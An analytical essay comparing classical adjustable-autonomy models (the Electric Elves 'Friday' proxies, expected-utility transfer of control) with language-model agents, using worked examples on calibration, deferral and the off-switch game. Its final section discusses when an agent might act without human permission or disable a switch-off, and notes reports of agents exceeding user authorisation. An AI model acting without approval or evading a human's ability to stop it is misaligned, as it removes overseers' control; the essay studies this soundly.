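# Do classical transfer-of-control models fit language-model agents?

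## Adjustable autonomy and language-model agents

In adjustable autonomy, a software agent's freedom to act changes during the work, with decisions passing between the agent and people. For example, a user might ask an assistant with access to their calendar and email to reorganise a week of meetings. If two meetings clash, the assistant can cancel one or ask first. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) use much the same case in their report *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, and they point out that the right answer can change within a single request. It may be acceptable for the assistant to move a routine appointment without asking, but not to cancel an important meeting.

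An assistant that acts alone may cancel a meeting its user needed to keep. If it asks first, it interrupts the user, who may be busy or on a plane, and the other attendees do not know whether to come until the user answers. An assistant that asks about everything would save its user very little work.

Researchers faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system that ran for more than six months at a research institute of the University of Southern California. Each researcher had a software proxy called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user to give talks. When Friday passed a decision to its user or took one back, it made what the field calls a transfer of control, in which one party gives another the right to make a particular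 decision.

An early version of Friday ran into both problems. It had learned from examples when to leave a decision to its user, but it then waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in a meeting room with no word. The designers then gave the user five minutes to reply, after which Friday acted by itself. When the five minutes ran out, one proxy wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its training examples.

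Several rules for choosing between acting and asking already existed. As Scerri and his co-authors recount, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel proposed in 1999 that an agent should hand over a decision whenever the expected benefit of doing so exceeds the expected benefit of acting. In the same year, Gunderson and Martin based the choice on uncertainty alone. Dorais and colleagues considered how much harm a wrong decision could do. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe replaced the single choice with a planned sequence of handovers, time limits and delays, and picked the sequence with the highest expected value. Each rule requires a person or program to supply a probability, a degree of uncertainty or the size of a potential harm.

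### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next, one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that its developers set by training. A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps using tools, such as a calendar, a mail program or a command line.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from the company that develops the Claude models, describes tool use as a loop. A programmer gives the model a list of tools and describes the inputs each one accepts. The model reads this list with the user's request and produces either ordinary text or a tool call, which is a structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs. Code outside the model carries out every call and adds the result to the history. The model then reads the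 longer history and produces its next output, and the loop repeats until the model stops calling tools.

For the clashing meetings, the model might search the calendar, look through the user's email, delete one event, and then message the people who had planned to attend. All four steps are tool calls with the same form, and the loop doesn't distinguish the deletion from the search, although only the deletion and the message affect other people. The model can also output a question to the user instead of a tool call, which ends the loop and returns control to the user.

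The code around the model can also force a transfer of control. Since that code carries out every tool call, it can hold a call until a person approves it, as many products do with a permission prompt. So a language-model agent may stop because the model produced a question or because the surrounding code required a stop. In Friday, by contrast, a single reasoning process decided when to transfer control, though users could add constraints to it.

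Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat an agent's autonomy as its developers' decision, separate from its capability. The same model with the same tools can consult its user before each action or work for hours without doing so. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy as emerging in use from the model's behaviour, the user's oversight habits and the product's design. Each description seems right about a different part of the system. A developer can fix the points at which the program must wait for approval, but it is much harder to fix when the model will ask on its own, because the developer never writes that rule.

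### What "opaque" means here

People often call language models opaque. Here the word means only that no designer wrote down the agent's estimates of how good its decisions are, or its rule for when to ask, and that nobody can read either of them off the weights.

For the later version of Friday, by contrast, the designers wrote a mathematical model with explicit terms for the quality of a decision, the chance of a reply and the harm from delay. A program used those terms to work out what to do, so anyone who disliked the result could look for the term responsible and change it.

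Developers of language models use prose to describe when a model should ask the user. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic tells the model to ask for clarification when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous, but counts it as a fault to check in more often than a simple task requires. Anthropic attaches no numbers to either instruction and presents its heuristics as aids to judgement that are neither decisive nor complete. Training can push a model towards such guidance, but the resulting tendency is spread across the weights, and no file specifies how much doubt will make the agent stop before, for example, cancelling a meeting.

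Researchers can still measure an agent that is opaque in this sense. They can ask the model for a probability, let it attempt many tasks and count the successes, or train a probe. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) defines a probe as a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it works. To build one, researchers need tasks whose outcomes they already know, so that the classifier can learn which internal patterns go with success. A probe therefore gives an estimate about the agent rather than uncovering a rule that someone put there, and researchers have to test its accuracy by experiment.

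Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Sarfati and colleagues treat it as an open question whether this text reflects the computation that produced the answer, and they design experiments to check. The text may therefore not show a user why an agent chose to act or to ask.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent states a probability that it will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define this quantity as the chance that an agent built on a given model completes a given task, based on the information available when someone asks. Unlike confidence in a single answer, the estimate concerns the outcome of a whole chain of steps.

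Such confidence estimates have two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match actual success rates. If an agent is well calibrated, it should succeed at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Two agents attempt the same ten calendar changes, and both get the same six right and the same four wrong. They differ only in the confidence they state beforehand.

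| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on each of the six successes | 60% | 95% |
| Confidence on each of the four failures | 60% | 85% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Agent A gives every task a 60% chance of success, and six out of ten succeed, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its estimates are all the same, though, so they can't help decide which changes to show the user. Agent B is badly calibrated, since it gives an 85% chance to four tasks that all fail. But it ranks every success above every failure, and showing the user anything rated below 90% would catch exactly the four mistakes.

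Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the first property, with zero being a perfect score. Researchers group predictions by stated confidence; *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten groups of equal width. They find the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate in each group, then average the gaps, weighting larger groups more heavily. For Agent B, six tasks have a gap of 5 percentage points and four have a gap of 85, which averages to 37 points, or an ECE of 0.37. The result depends somewhat on where the boundaries between groups fall, so the same paper repeats the calculation with groups that hold equal numbers of predictions.

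AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. Agent B gives the success higher confidence in all 24 and scores 1, while Agent A gives both the same confidence in every pair and scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss. If Agent B had given 97% to one of its failures, above all six successes, it would have ranked six pairs wrongly and scored 0.75.

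The two faults need different remedies. AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers, as Sarfati and colleagues explain, so rescaling them without changing their order leaves it unchanged. A developer with a record of Agent B's past results could relabel its 85% as something close to zero and have a well-calibrated agent, as long as new tasks resemble the old ones. No relabelling can help Agent A, because its numbers lack the information needed to separate its good changes from its bad ones. A low ECE can hide this fault. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) also warns that a perfectly calibrated model can still fail to tell right answers from wrong ones.

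A rule that compares acting with asking needs some calibration, or it will compare the wrong quantities. It also needs some discrimination in order to treat good and bad decisions of equal importance differently. Without discrimination, it can still respond to the stakes by asking about important meetings and acting on minor ones.

### Three assumptions

The classical rules assume known decision quality, a usable model of the person, and a defined set of decisions. None of these requires certainty. Scerri and his co-authors expected an agent to be unsure when its user would reply and how good the reply would be, but to have probabilities for both that were good enough to compare courses of action.

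Decision quality, in this literature, is the expected value of the decision a given party would make, counting the cost of mistakes. To determine who should decide, an agent must know both its own decision quality and the person's. Benchmark tests provide evidence about the agent's. Kaddour and colleagues took 100 software-repair tasks and asked models for a probability of success before, during and after each attempt. They then compared the answers with the outcomes, using AUROC for discrimination and ECE among their measures of calibration. Training experiments try to improve such estimates or the choices that depend on them. Even a perfect score on these tests would not establish decision quality, because a probability of success gives the likelihood of an error but not its cost. With the same 90% chance of being right, the expected cost of error is higher for an appointment with the division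 director than for a routine one.

A usable model of the person has to cover whether and how soon they will reply and how good the reply is likely to be, and it should include how disruptive the interruption would be. Friday could not always detect whether its user had read a message. With today's agents there is a further difficulty, because the person may reply at once and still decide badly. Mirsky and colleagues warn that handing over a decision achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. Experiments can test how well people review agents' proposed actions, while usage records show how often people approve, interrupt or stop looking in ordinary work. Neither kind of evidence can fully replace the other, because a laboratory reviewer knows that the task is to review, which a busy user may half forget.

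The remaining assumption, that someone has listed the decisions in advance, was easy to satisfy in Electric Elves. The system applied its reasoning about autonomy to only four decisions: whether a user would attend a meeting on time, whether to close an auction for a role, whether a user was willing to take a role, and what to order for lunch. A language-model agent with a command line has only one tool, but it can enter any command, so there is no practical limit on what it can do and its designers cannot list its decisions in advance. Benchmarks are weak evidence here because their builders choose the tasks beforehand. Records of deployed agents and reports of agents exceeding what their users had authorised are more informative, although failure reports cannot be used to calculate a rate without a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong.

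The other two assumptions depend on this one. An agent might delete a calendar entry as a minor step in tidying up the user's week. If the system doesn't treat the deletion as a decision, no rule compares the agent's judgement with the user's, however well the system could estimate both.

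## The transfer-of-control model and what it must be told

### Four older rules

A program that recognises a decision still needs a way to choose who should make it. Scerri and colleagues reviewed four rules from the 1990s before they proposed their own. The most general of the four weighs costs against benefits. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) applied this kind of reasoning to software that decides whether to interrupt someone with a message. The software subtracts the expected cost of an alert from its expected benefit. The cost depends on the alert's form, such as whether it covers part of the screen, and on what the user is paying attention to. Since the software can't observe attention directly, it weights the cost in each possible state of attention by the probability of that state.

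Suppose an alert does 5 units of harm if the user is concentrating and 1 if they are idle. If there is a 60% chance that they are concentrating and a 40% chance that they are idle, the expected harm is 3.4, and the alert is worthwhile only if its expected benefit is greater. The rule for transferring control similarly compares the expected utility of asking with that of acting, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is.

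The other three rules each rely on a single consideration. Gunderson and Martin's agent hands over control when uncertainty is high. Dorais and colleagues, writing about systems for use on Mars, have the agent hand over when serious harm is possible. Ferguson, Allen and Miller's agent hands over when it lacks the ability to make the decision.

These three rules need less information, but they can give strange results. An agent that considers only its uncertainty will treat a lunch order and a meeting with the division director alike if it is 70% sure about both. An agent that considers only harm will ask about the director's meeting even if the director has just written to cancel it. The ability rule helps only when the agent can't make the decision at all, which leaves out the common case of an agent that can decide but may decide badly. Comparing expected utilities covers all of these cases,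 if someone can supply the numbers.

Scerri and his co-authors had a different complaint, that all four rules make a single choice between acting and handing over control. Earlier researchers had commonly assumed that a person would answer promptly when asked. That assumption was fair for LookOut, a calendar assistant Horvitz designed for a user at a workstation, but poor for Friday, whose user might be driving to a meeting while six colleagues waited in the room.

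### What went wrong with the learned rules

The first version of Friday learned when to ask its user before acting. Each time it faced a decision, it recorded a dozen attributes of the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. C4.5, a standard learning algorithm, turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching series of tests on the attributes. One tree chose an action and the other chose whether to ask first.

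This version waited indefinitely for replies until the designers added a five-minute limit, after which it wrongly cancelled meetings. One Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else. The Friday that had cancelled the division director's meeting also volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give.

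When no one answered within the time limit, the decision returned to Friday, whether or not Friday could make it well. Scerri and his colleagues concluded that Friday had to weigh the harm its own mistakes could do, look for ways to gain time with little disruption, and plan far enough ahead to see that one long delay is better than 50 short ones. They accepted that the decision trees might eventually have learned all this, but only from a very large amount of training data.

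### The parts of the model

The 2002 model starts with one decision, d, and the designers then list the parties able to make it. For Friday, d was most often whether its user would attend a meeting at the scheduled time, which either Friday or the user could decide. In an auction to choose the next presenter, either the agent running the auction or the team's human leader could decide.

In the model, EQ(t) is the quality of a party's decision at time t, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. This quality can change with time. For example, a user who is unsure in the morning whether they will be late for a meeting may know ten minutes before it starts.

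P(t) is the probability density of a party's response time, so the area under its curve between two times is the chance of a reply in that interval. For example, if the area up to five minutes is 0.4, there is a 40% chance of a reply within five minutes.

The wait cost, W(t), is the loss that has built up by time t because nobody has decided. For a meeting, it comes mostly from people sitting in a room with no word from the missing colleague. W(t) never falls, and it stops rising at a deadline.

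The last element is the postponing action, D, which does some immediate harm but gains some time. If Friday delays a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the next few minutes of waiting do as little harm as they would have done 15 minutes before the start.

If a party decides at time t, the result is worth the quality of the decision minus the cost of the wait, or EQ(t) − W(t). The agent doesn't know when a reply will come, so it averages this value over every possible reply time:

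EU = ∫₀^∞ P(t) × (EQ(t) − W(t)) dt

EU is expected utility. A quick reply contributes nearly the full quality of the person's decision, while a late one contributes less and can even contribute a negative amount. In the model, an agent that decides by itself does so immediately, so there is nothing to average, and the expected utility of acting alone is the agent's own EQ(0) minus W(0).

### Strategies and taking control back

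Each transfer-of-control strategy is written as a string of letters, with H for the human user, A for the agent and D for a postponing action. A number in brackets is a time limit in minutes. Under H(5)A, the agent asks the user, waits up to five minutes for a reply, and makes the decision itself if none has come. Under H alone, it asks and waits indefinitely. Under ADAH, it tries to decide, postpones the activity if it fails, tries again, and finally turns to the user.

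To value H(5)A, one splits the calculation at the five-minute mark:

EU = ∫₀⁵ P(t) × (user's EQ(t) − W(t)) dt + R × (agent's EQ(5) − W(5))

R is the chance that the user hasn't replied within five minutes. The older rules could compare only A with H, but here the agent has to search among many strategies. Three parties and four handovers allow 81 different sequences, not counting time limits or postponements.

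To narrow the search, the paper shows that an agent should eventually take control back if, at some moment before the deadline, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the difference between the user's decision quality and its own. This becomes more likely if costs build up faster, the user is less likely to reply, or the agent's decisions are nearly as good as the user's.

Suppose that losses from waiting build up at a steady rate and that the chance of a reply in the next minute never changes. If the agent was right to ask, it should then keep waiting indefinitely, even though the total loss may become large. It can't recover what it has already lost, and the prospects for the next minute are the same as they were at the start.

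Similarly, a postponing action is worthwhile if it saves more in expected wait costs than it costs to carry out. In Scerri and colleagues' example, the benefit is greatest when the user is neither very likely nor very unlikely to reply soon, because a user who is about to reply doesn't need the extra time and an unreachable user won't use it. Scerri and colleagues also prove that no fixed number of postponements is best for every situation.

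### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an assistant must resolve a clash between two meetings. A correct decision is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth −2. The user is always right when they answer, and their response time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 minutes, so the chance of a reply in the next minute is about 5% however long the assistant has already waited. Half of all replies come within 14 minutes, but about one in 20 takes more than an hour. Each minute of waiting subtracts 0.2 up to a deadline of 60 minutes, and nothing after that.

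If the assistant asks, it will wait 20 minutes on average. Waiting past the deadline adds no penalty, so the average penalized wait is slightly shorter, at 20 × (1 − e⁻³), or about 19 minutes. At 0.2 a minute, the expected penalty is 3.8, so asking is worth 10 − 3.8, or about 6.2.

If the assistant has a probability p of being right, acting at once is worth 10p − 2(1 − p), or 12p − 2. This is higher than 6.2, the value of asking, only when p is above about 0.68, so the assistant should act at once above that threshold and ask otherwise. Acting is worth 8.8 with a 90% chance of being right and 4 with a 50% chance.

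The 68% threshold depends largely on how much value is lost while waiting for an answer, so the same level of confidence can justify acting in one situation but not in another. If waiting lost no value, asking would be worth the full 10, and the assistant should act only when certain. If each minute of waiting lost twice as much value, asking would be worth about 2.4, and a 37% chance of success would be enough to justify acting.

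In this example the assistant gains nothing from a time limit, because the penalty for waiting grows at a constant rate and the chance of a reply never changes. Now suppose the meeting starts in 20 minutes and the deadline is still at 60 minutes. The penalty is 0.2 a minute until the meeting starts and 1 a minute afterwards, because colleagues are sitting in the room. The table compares four strategies for an assistant with a 50% chance of being right.

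| Strategy | Value if waiting always costs 0.2 a minute | Value if the cost rises to 1 a minute after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A: act at once | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| H(5)A: ask, then act after 5 minutes | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| H(20)A: ask, then act after 20 minutes | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| H: ask and keep waiting | 6.2 | 1.1 |

Waiting indefinitely is the best strategy in the middle column and the worst in the right-hand one. Each extra minute of waiting brings about a 5% chance of replacing a decision worth 4 with one worth 10, a gain of roughly 0.3. That is more than the 0.2 lost per minute before the meeting starts but less than the 1 lost per minute afterwards, so the assistant should wait until the meeting starts, at 20 minutes, and then decide. Someone choosing only between A and H would have picked A and missed this strategy.

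The assistant could also delay the meeting by 20 minutes, with a penalty of 1. Delaying when the meeting is due to start gives another 20 minutes in which waiting does little harm. The net value of the delay is about 4.3, compared with 4 for deciding immediately, so it is just worthwhile. With a penalty of 2, it would not be. But if every further delay also carried a penalty of only 1, the same calculation would favour delaying again at each new start time, and the meeting could slip repeatedly, much as it did under the learned rule. In the later version of Friday, the designers made the penalty depend on how often the meeting had already moved, and set it so that Friday would effectively never choose a fourth delay.

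### From the formula to a working assistant

The calculations above assume that the user stays in one place and is always equally easy to reach. Friday's users moved around, so the designers made the model a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the situations an agent could be in, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward for each step. A standard algorithm then computes the best action for every situation. Friday's MDP for a single meeting had about 2,800 situations, largely because the designers divided time finely.

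*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes one plan this process produced. If the user hasn't arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. If the user hasn't answered by the start, Friday waits five more minutes, then delays the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority. Friday doesn't have to commit to this sequence, because it can look up the best action again whenever the user moves or replies.

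Scerri and his co-authors also calculated the value of simple strategies under realistic conditions. In one case, the user was in their office and had an active part in a small upcoming meeting. Acting alone was worth 14.8, and asking with a time limit was worth 41.9. Asking and waiting forever was worth −277, because they assumed that wait costs rise exponentially. In another case, the user was away from the department and had a passive part in a large meeting. Acting alone and asking with a time limit were both worth 14.6, so asking added nothing.

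Ten people used Friday heavily over seven months in 2000, and the system monitored nearly 700 meetings. After the MDP replaced the decision trees, Friday never repeated the earlier failures. Its remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes sooner than necessary. This is good evidence that the approach worked in that office, but it is less clear how far the result extends. Several of the users had built the system, and the paper acknowledges that subjective feedback made it hard to say whether a decision was optimal.

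Scerri and his co-authors tried to show that the model had wider use. The best strategy involved more than one transfer of control in about 70% of computer-generated problems with three to 25 parties. They also applied the model to an experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, who had measured how four control systems for remotely operated robots performed as the operator paid them less attention. The calculated curves had the same general shape as the measured ones. But Scerri's team chose how to represent each control system after the results were available, so the match is weaker evidence than an advance prediction would have been.

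A fixed rule can be enough to replace an MDP when the inputs hardly change from one decision to the next. The system's auctions for presenters were much alike, with similar harm from delay and a fairly steady pattern of bids. The designers replaced the MDP with three lines of code in which the auctioneer always gave people a certain time and then decided. When tested on records of past auctions, the program closed them at nearly the recorded times.

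### Where the numbers came from

The model allows for uncertainty about the user, but it needs usable estimates. Scerri and his co-authors acknowledged that the agent picks the best strategy only if its designer has correct models of how well people decide and how likely they are to respond.

The designers estimated that users would take an average of five minutes to respond to a dialogue box on their workstation and an hour to respond on a handheld computer. A decision about giving a research presentation took about two days. The designers assumed that the user's decisions were about as good as Friday's in some cases and ten times as good in others, depending on the importance of the meeting. Such rough estimates were feasible because the designers worked with the users every day and Friday made the same few decisions repeatedly.

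The working system relied on the stronger assumption that any user who replied was right. If a user asked for a 15-minute delay, the program planned as if they would arrive on time for the later meeting. This was reasonable for a question about the user's own movements, but it is much less reasonable when an agent asks whether a command could damage a database, because the user may know less about that than the agent does. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2009) later noted that existing methods had failed to address inconsistent decisions. They also criticised the common practice of dividing time into steps, which makes the resulting plans less accurate.

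Friday's decision quality was easier to calculate than a language-model agent's. For a proposed 15-minute delay, the designers could list the times at which the user might arrive, estimate the probability of each from the user's location, and assign a penalty to each error. Chalupsky and colleagues report that Friday could also learn some of these probabilities, including the chance that a user would arrive on time. Designers may have no comparable list of outcomes when a language-model agent proposes to run a command. Mirsky and colleagues recommend extending transfer-of-control models to cover permissions, the availability of people, uncertainty about the results of tool calls, and whether the agent can reverse them.

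The 2002 model also treats each decision in isolation. The 2002 paper acknowledges that this is a simplification, since sending a user many questions at once lowers the chance of a prompt answer to any of them. The problem was manageable for Friday, which had only a few types of decision to make. A language-model agent may make dozens of tool calls in an hour, and the estimate of P(t) for one question will depend on how many others are already queued.

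The table below lists the inputs that the designers of such a system have to supply. The last column gives possible sources, whose accuracy would need to be tested by experiment. A wrong input can change the agent's choice even if the rest of the calculation is sound.

| Input | Who supplied it in Electric Elves | What could supply it for a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| The decision, d | The designers, who chose four types of decision in advance | A list of tool calls that the surrounding code holds for approval; the model's own judgement that a step needs a decision; an outside reviewer |
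| The parties able to decide | The designers: usually Friday and its user, or the team leader for auctions | The product's settings and the organisation's permissions, possibly including a second model as reviewer |
| The agent's decision quality, EQ(t) | The MDP, using the designers' costs and probabilities of the user's arrival | The model's stated probability of success, a probe, or its record on similar tasks, combined with a separate estimate of the cost of errors |
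| The person's decision quality, EQ(t) | The designers, who assumed that any reply was correct | Experiments on how well people review proposed actions; records of approvals that users later regretted or reversed |
| Response times, P(t) | The designers' estimates for each device and type of decision, with location data from calendars, satellite positioning, infrared sensors and computer activity | Logs of how quickly this user has answered before, adjusted for time of day, device and the number of questions waiting |
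| The wait cost, W(t), and its deadline | The designers, based on how late the user would be and on details of the meeting | A deadline from the user; the schedules of other people or programs that depend on the result |
| The value and cost of postponing | The designers, based on the length of the delay, the number of people attending and how often the meeting had already moved | The model's estimate of what can safely wait; tools that save a draft or work on a copy, with costs that someone has to estimate for each task |
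| The cost of interrupting | The designers, who set a higher cost for a phone message than for a dialogue box | The user's notification settings and calendar; records of ignored or dismissed prompts |
| Actions the agent must or must not take | Users, through a tool for entering constraints | Permission rules set by the user or their organisation, which the surrounding code can enforce |

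## What the model does when its estimates are wrong

### The cost of overconfidence

In the calendar example, acting at once was worth 12p − 2 and asking was worth about 6.2, so the assistant should act at once only if p, its probability of being right, is above about 0.68. That calculation used the true value of p, but a real assistant has to use an estimate.

Kaddour and colleagues found that one coding model gave its finished software repairs an average 73% chance of success, when only 35% of them worked. With those figures, the calendar assistant values acting at 12 × 0.73 − 2, or 6.76. It therefore acts, because asking is worth only 6.2. But the actual value of acting is 12 × 0.35 − 2, or 2.2, so the assistant loses about 4.0 compared with asking, when it expected to gain about 0.6. The two percentages are only illustrative, since they are averages over 100 repair tasks. The rule needs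 a probability for each decision, and calendar assistants may have quite different rates.

A wrong estimate does harm only if it and the true probability are on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss is then 12 times the distance between the true probability and the threshold, however large the error. An assistant that claims 99% when the true probability is 80% loses nothing, because it should act anyway. If the true probability is 35%, it loses 4.0 whether it claims 70% or 99%.

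The harm also depends on the penalty for waiting. If there were no penalty, the assistant would still ask at an estimate of 73%. Doubling the penalty would reduce the value of asking to 2.4, so the same overestimate would lose only 0.2.

Overconfidence can also make an agent take back control too early. In the model of Scerri and colleagues, how long an agent should wait depends partly on how much better the user's decision would be than its own. An agent that overrates itself will underestimate that difference. Suppose the chance of a reply is still about 5% a minute, but the penalty for each minute of waiting starts at zero and rises by 0.02 every minute. With a true success rate of 35%, the assistant should wait almost 20 minutes before deciding alone. If it estimates that rate at 73%, it will wait only about eight minutes.

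### Bias and poor discrimination

If an assistant's estimates are always 38 percentage points too high, its developers can subtract 38 points from each one. An estimate of 73% then becomes 35%, and the assistant asks. Platt scaling is a more flexible correction that fits an S-shaped curve to convert stated confidence into a probability of success. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to the same coding model's estimates, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01.

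The correction left the model's AUROC at 0.58, so it was no better than before at recognising its bad repairs.

If an agent's confidence is unrelated to its success, an accurate correction replaces its estimate for every task with its overall success rate. An agent following the rule will then either always ask or always act when the stakes are equal. The table compares five invented assistants that each face 100 decisions with the payoffs of the calendar example.

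| Assistant | Probability it uses | AUROC | What the rule does | Average value per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% success rate, uncorrected | 73% for every task | 0.5 | Always acts | 2.2 |
| 35% success rate, corrected | 35% for every task | 0.5 | Always asks | 6.2 |
| 35% success rate, corrected, with some discrimination | 95% for 20 tasks, 20% for 80 | 0.76 | Acts on 20, asks about 80 | 6.8 |
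| 75% success rate, corrected | 75% for every task | 0.5 | Always acts | 7.0 |
| 75% success rate, corrected, with some discrimination | 95% for 60 tasks, 45% for 40 | 0.82 | Acts on 60, asks about 40 | 8.1 |

Correcting the bias raises the first assistant's average from 2.2 to 6.2, but its user now has to answer 100 questions. The 6.2 also depends on replies still taking 20 minutes on average, which is unlikely with so many questions waiting. The third assistant gains only another 0.6 from discrimination, but it can handle 20 tasks by itself.

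Weak discrimination can be no more useful than none. Suppose an assistant has a 42% chance of success on half its tasks and a 28% chance on the other half. Its average is 35% and its AUROC is about 0.58, much like the coding model's. Both groups are well below the 68% threshold, so the assistant asks about everything, as it would if it couldn't tell them apart. If the penalty for waiting were doubled, the threshold would fall to 37%, and the assistant would do better to act alone on the first group and ask about the second. A developer can't tell from AUROC alone whether a model's discrimination is useful. Another model with the same score might almost always succeed on a few tasks, and those would be worth leaving to it.

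Correcting wrong estimates also depends on a record of the agent's own decisions. Once an assistant asks about everything, that record stops growing unless someone logs what the assistant would have done. Without that log, the assistant might improve without anyone noticing, and it would keep asking.

### The reject option and learning to defer

In 1970 Chow analysed a similar choice for classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to a category. His classifier could reject a case, meaning decline to answer it, and take a fixed loss. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, formally state the resulting rule, which is to reject a case when the expected loss from the best answer exceeds the loss from rejecting. The same rule applies to the calendar example, where a wrong decision loses 12 compared with the ideal result of 10, and asking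 loses 3.8. The assistant should therefore ask when 12(1 − p) is more than 3.8, which again gives a threshold of 68%.

The accuracy of the classifier's probability estimates matters most near the threshold for answering. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), there are two possible answers, and the penalty for declining to answer is a fifth of the penalty for an error. The classifier should answer whenever one of them is more than 80% likely, so it should answer whether the probability is 88% or 96%.

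It can be hard to assign a loss to rejection, so Franc and colleagues consider two alternatives. A designer can set a maximum average loss for the cases the classifier answers and let it answer as many as possible, or fix the share of cases it must answer and minimise the loss on those. They prove that both alternatives lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, which is to answer when the expected loss is below some threshold and reject when it is above. A score that correctly ranks cases by expected loss is enough to build this strategy.

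So a designer could let an assistant make half its decisions alone without estimating a wait cost. The score would have to reflect the stakes as well as the chance of error. If the assistant gave every decision the same score, it would have to choose at random which half to ask about.

Chow's derivation assumes that the probabilities are fully known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) says they are usually unknown in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimates contain mistakes. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each category and reports better results on remote-sensing images. An assistant's developers might similarly set a stricter threshold for deleting events than for moving them, if past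 results showed that the assistant was more overconfident about deletions.

A fixed rejection cost also ignores differences in how well the person will decide. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, includes the person's decisions in the cost. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) dates the first such framework to 2018, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits it to Madras and colleagues. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) explains that the problem reduces to the reject option if the cost of deferring is constant.

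Suppose the calendar assistant is 60% likely to be right about each of two decisions, so acting is worth 5.2 in both cases. The first is about the user's own preferences, which the user gets right 95% of the time. Asking is then worth 5.6, so the assistant should ask. The second is about how a command affects a shared calendar, and the user would be right only 55% of the time. Asking is then worth 0.8, so the assistant should act, even though it is no more confident than in the first case.

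The method in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains a classifier together with a rejector, which chooses whether the classifier or the expert should answer. Training treats deferring as one more possible answer and favours it on examples that the expert got right. The rejector can be useful even with an excellent classifier because, as *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) points out, the expert may have information that the classifier lacks.

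This approach doesn't require anyone to specify the agent's or the person's decision quality. Instead, the developers need examples of the person's decisions that resemble future cases. Friday's first version had too few examples and over-generalised. The basic formulation of learning to defer covers only a single prediction and leaves out wait costs and time limits, so it can't replace a full transfer-of-control strategy.

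### The off-switch game

All these rules assume that a person who receives a decision really controls it. An agent with powerful tools might be able to act without waiting for that person, or disable whatever would stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to do neither.

In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise U but is unsure what U is, while the person knows.

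Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10 to the person. The table gives the value of acting and of waiting at three levels of confidence. In the last column, the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act without waiting | Wait for a person who is always right | Wait for a person who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
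| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

If the person is always right, the robot never does better by acting without permission. The person allows good actions and blocks bad ones, so waiting avoids the possible loss without giving up the possible gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any belief the robot has about U. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

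The result changes if the person can make mistakes. A robot that is 95% sure its action is good does better to act, because by its estimate the person will block good actions more often than bad ones. But if the robot is overconfident and the true probability is 60%, acting is worth 2 and waiting would have been worth 5. A small penalty for waiting can also lead the robot to act, even if the person never makes mistakes. The original game has no such penalty, but with a penalty of 1, the robot that is 95% sure would act.

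In the paper's own model of human error, people are more likely to choose wrongly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution, its incentive to wait is:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

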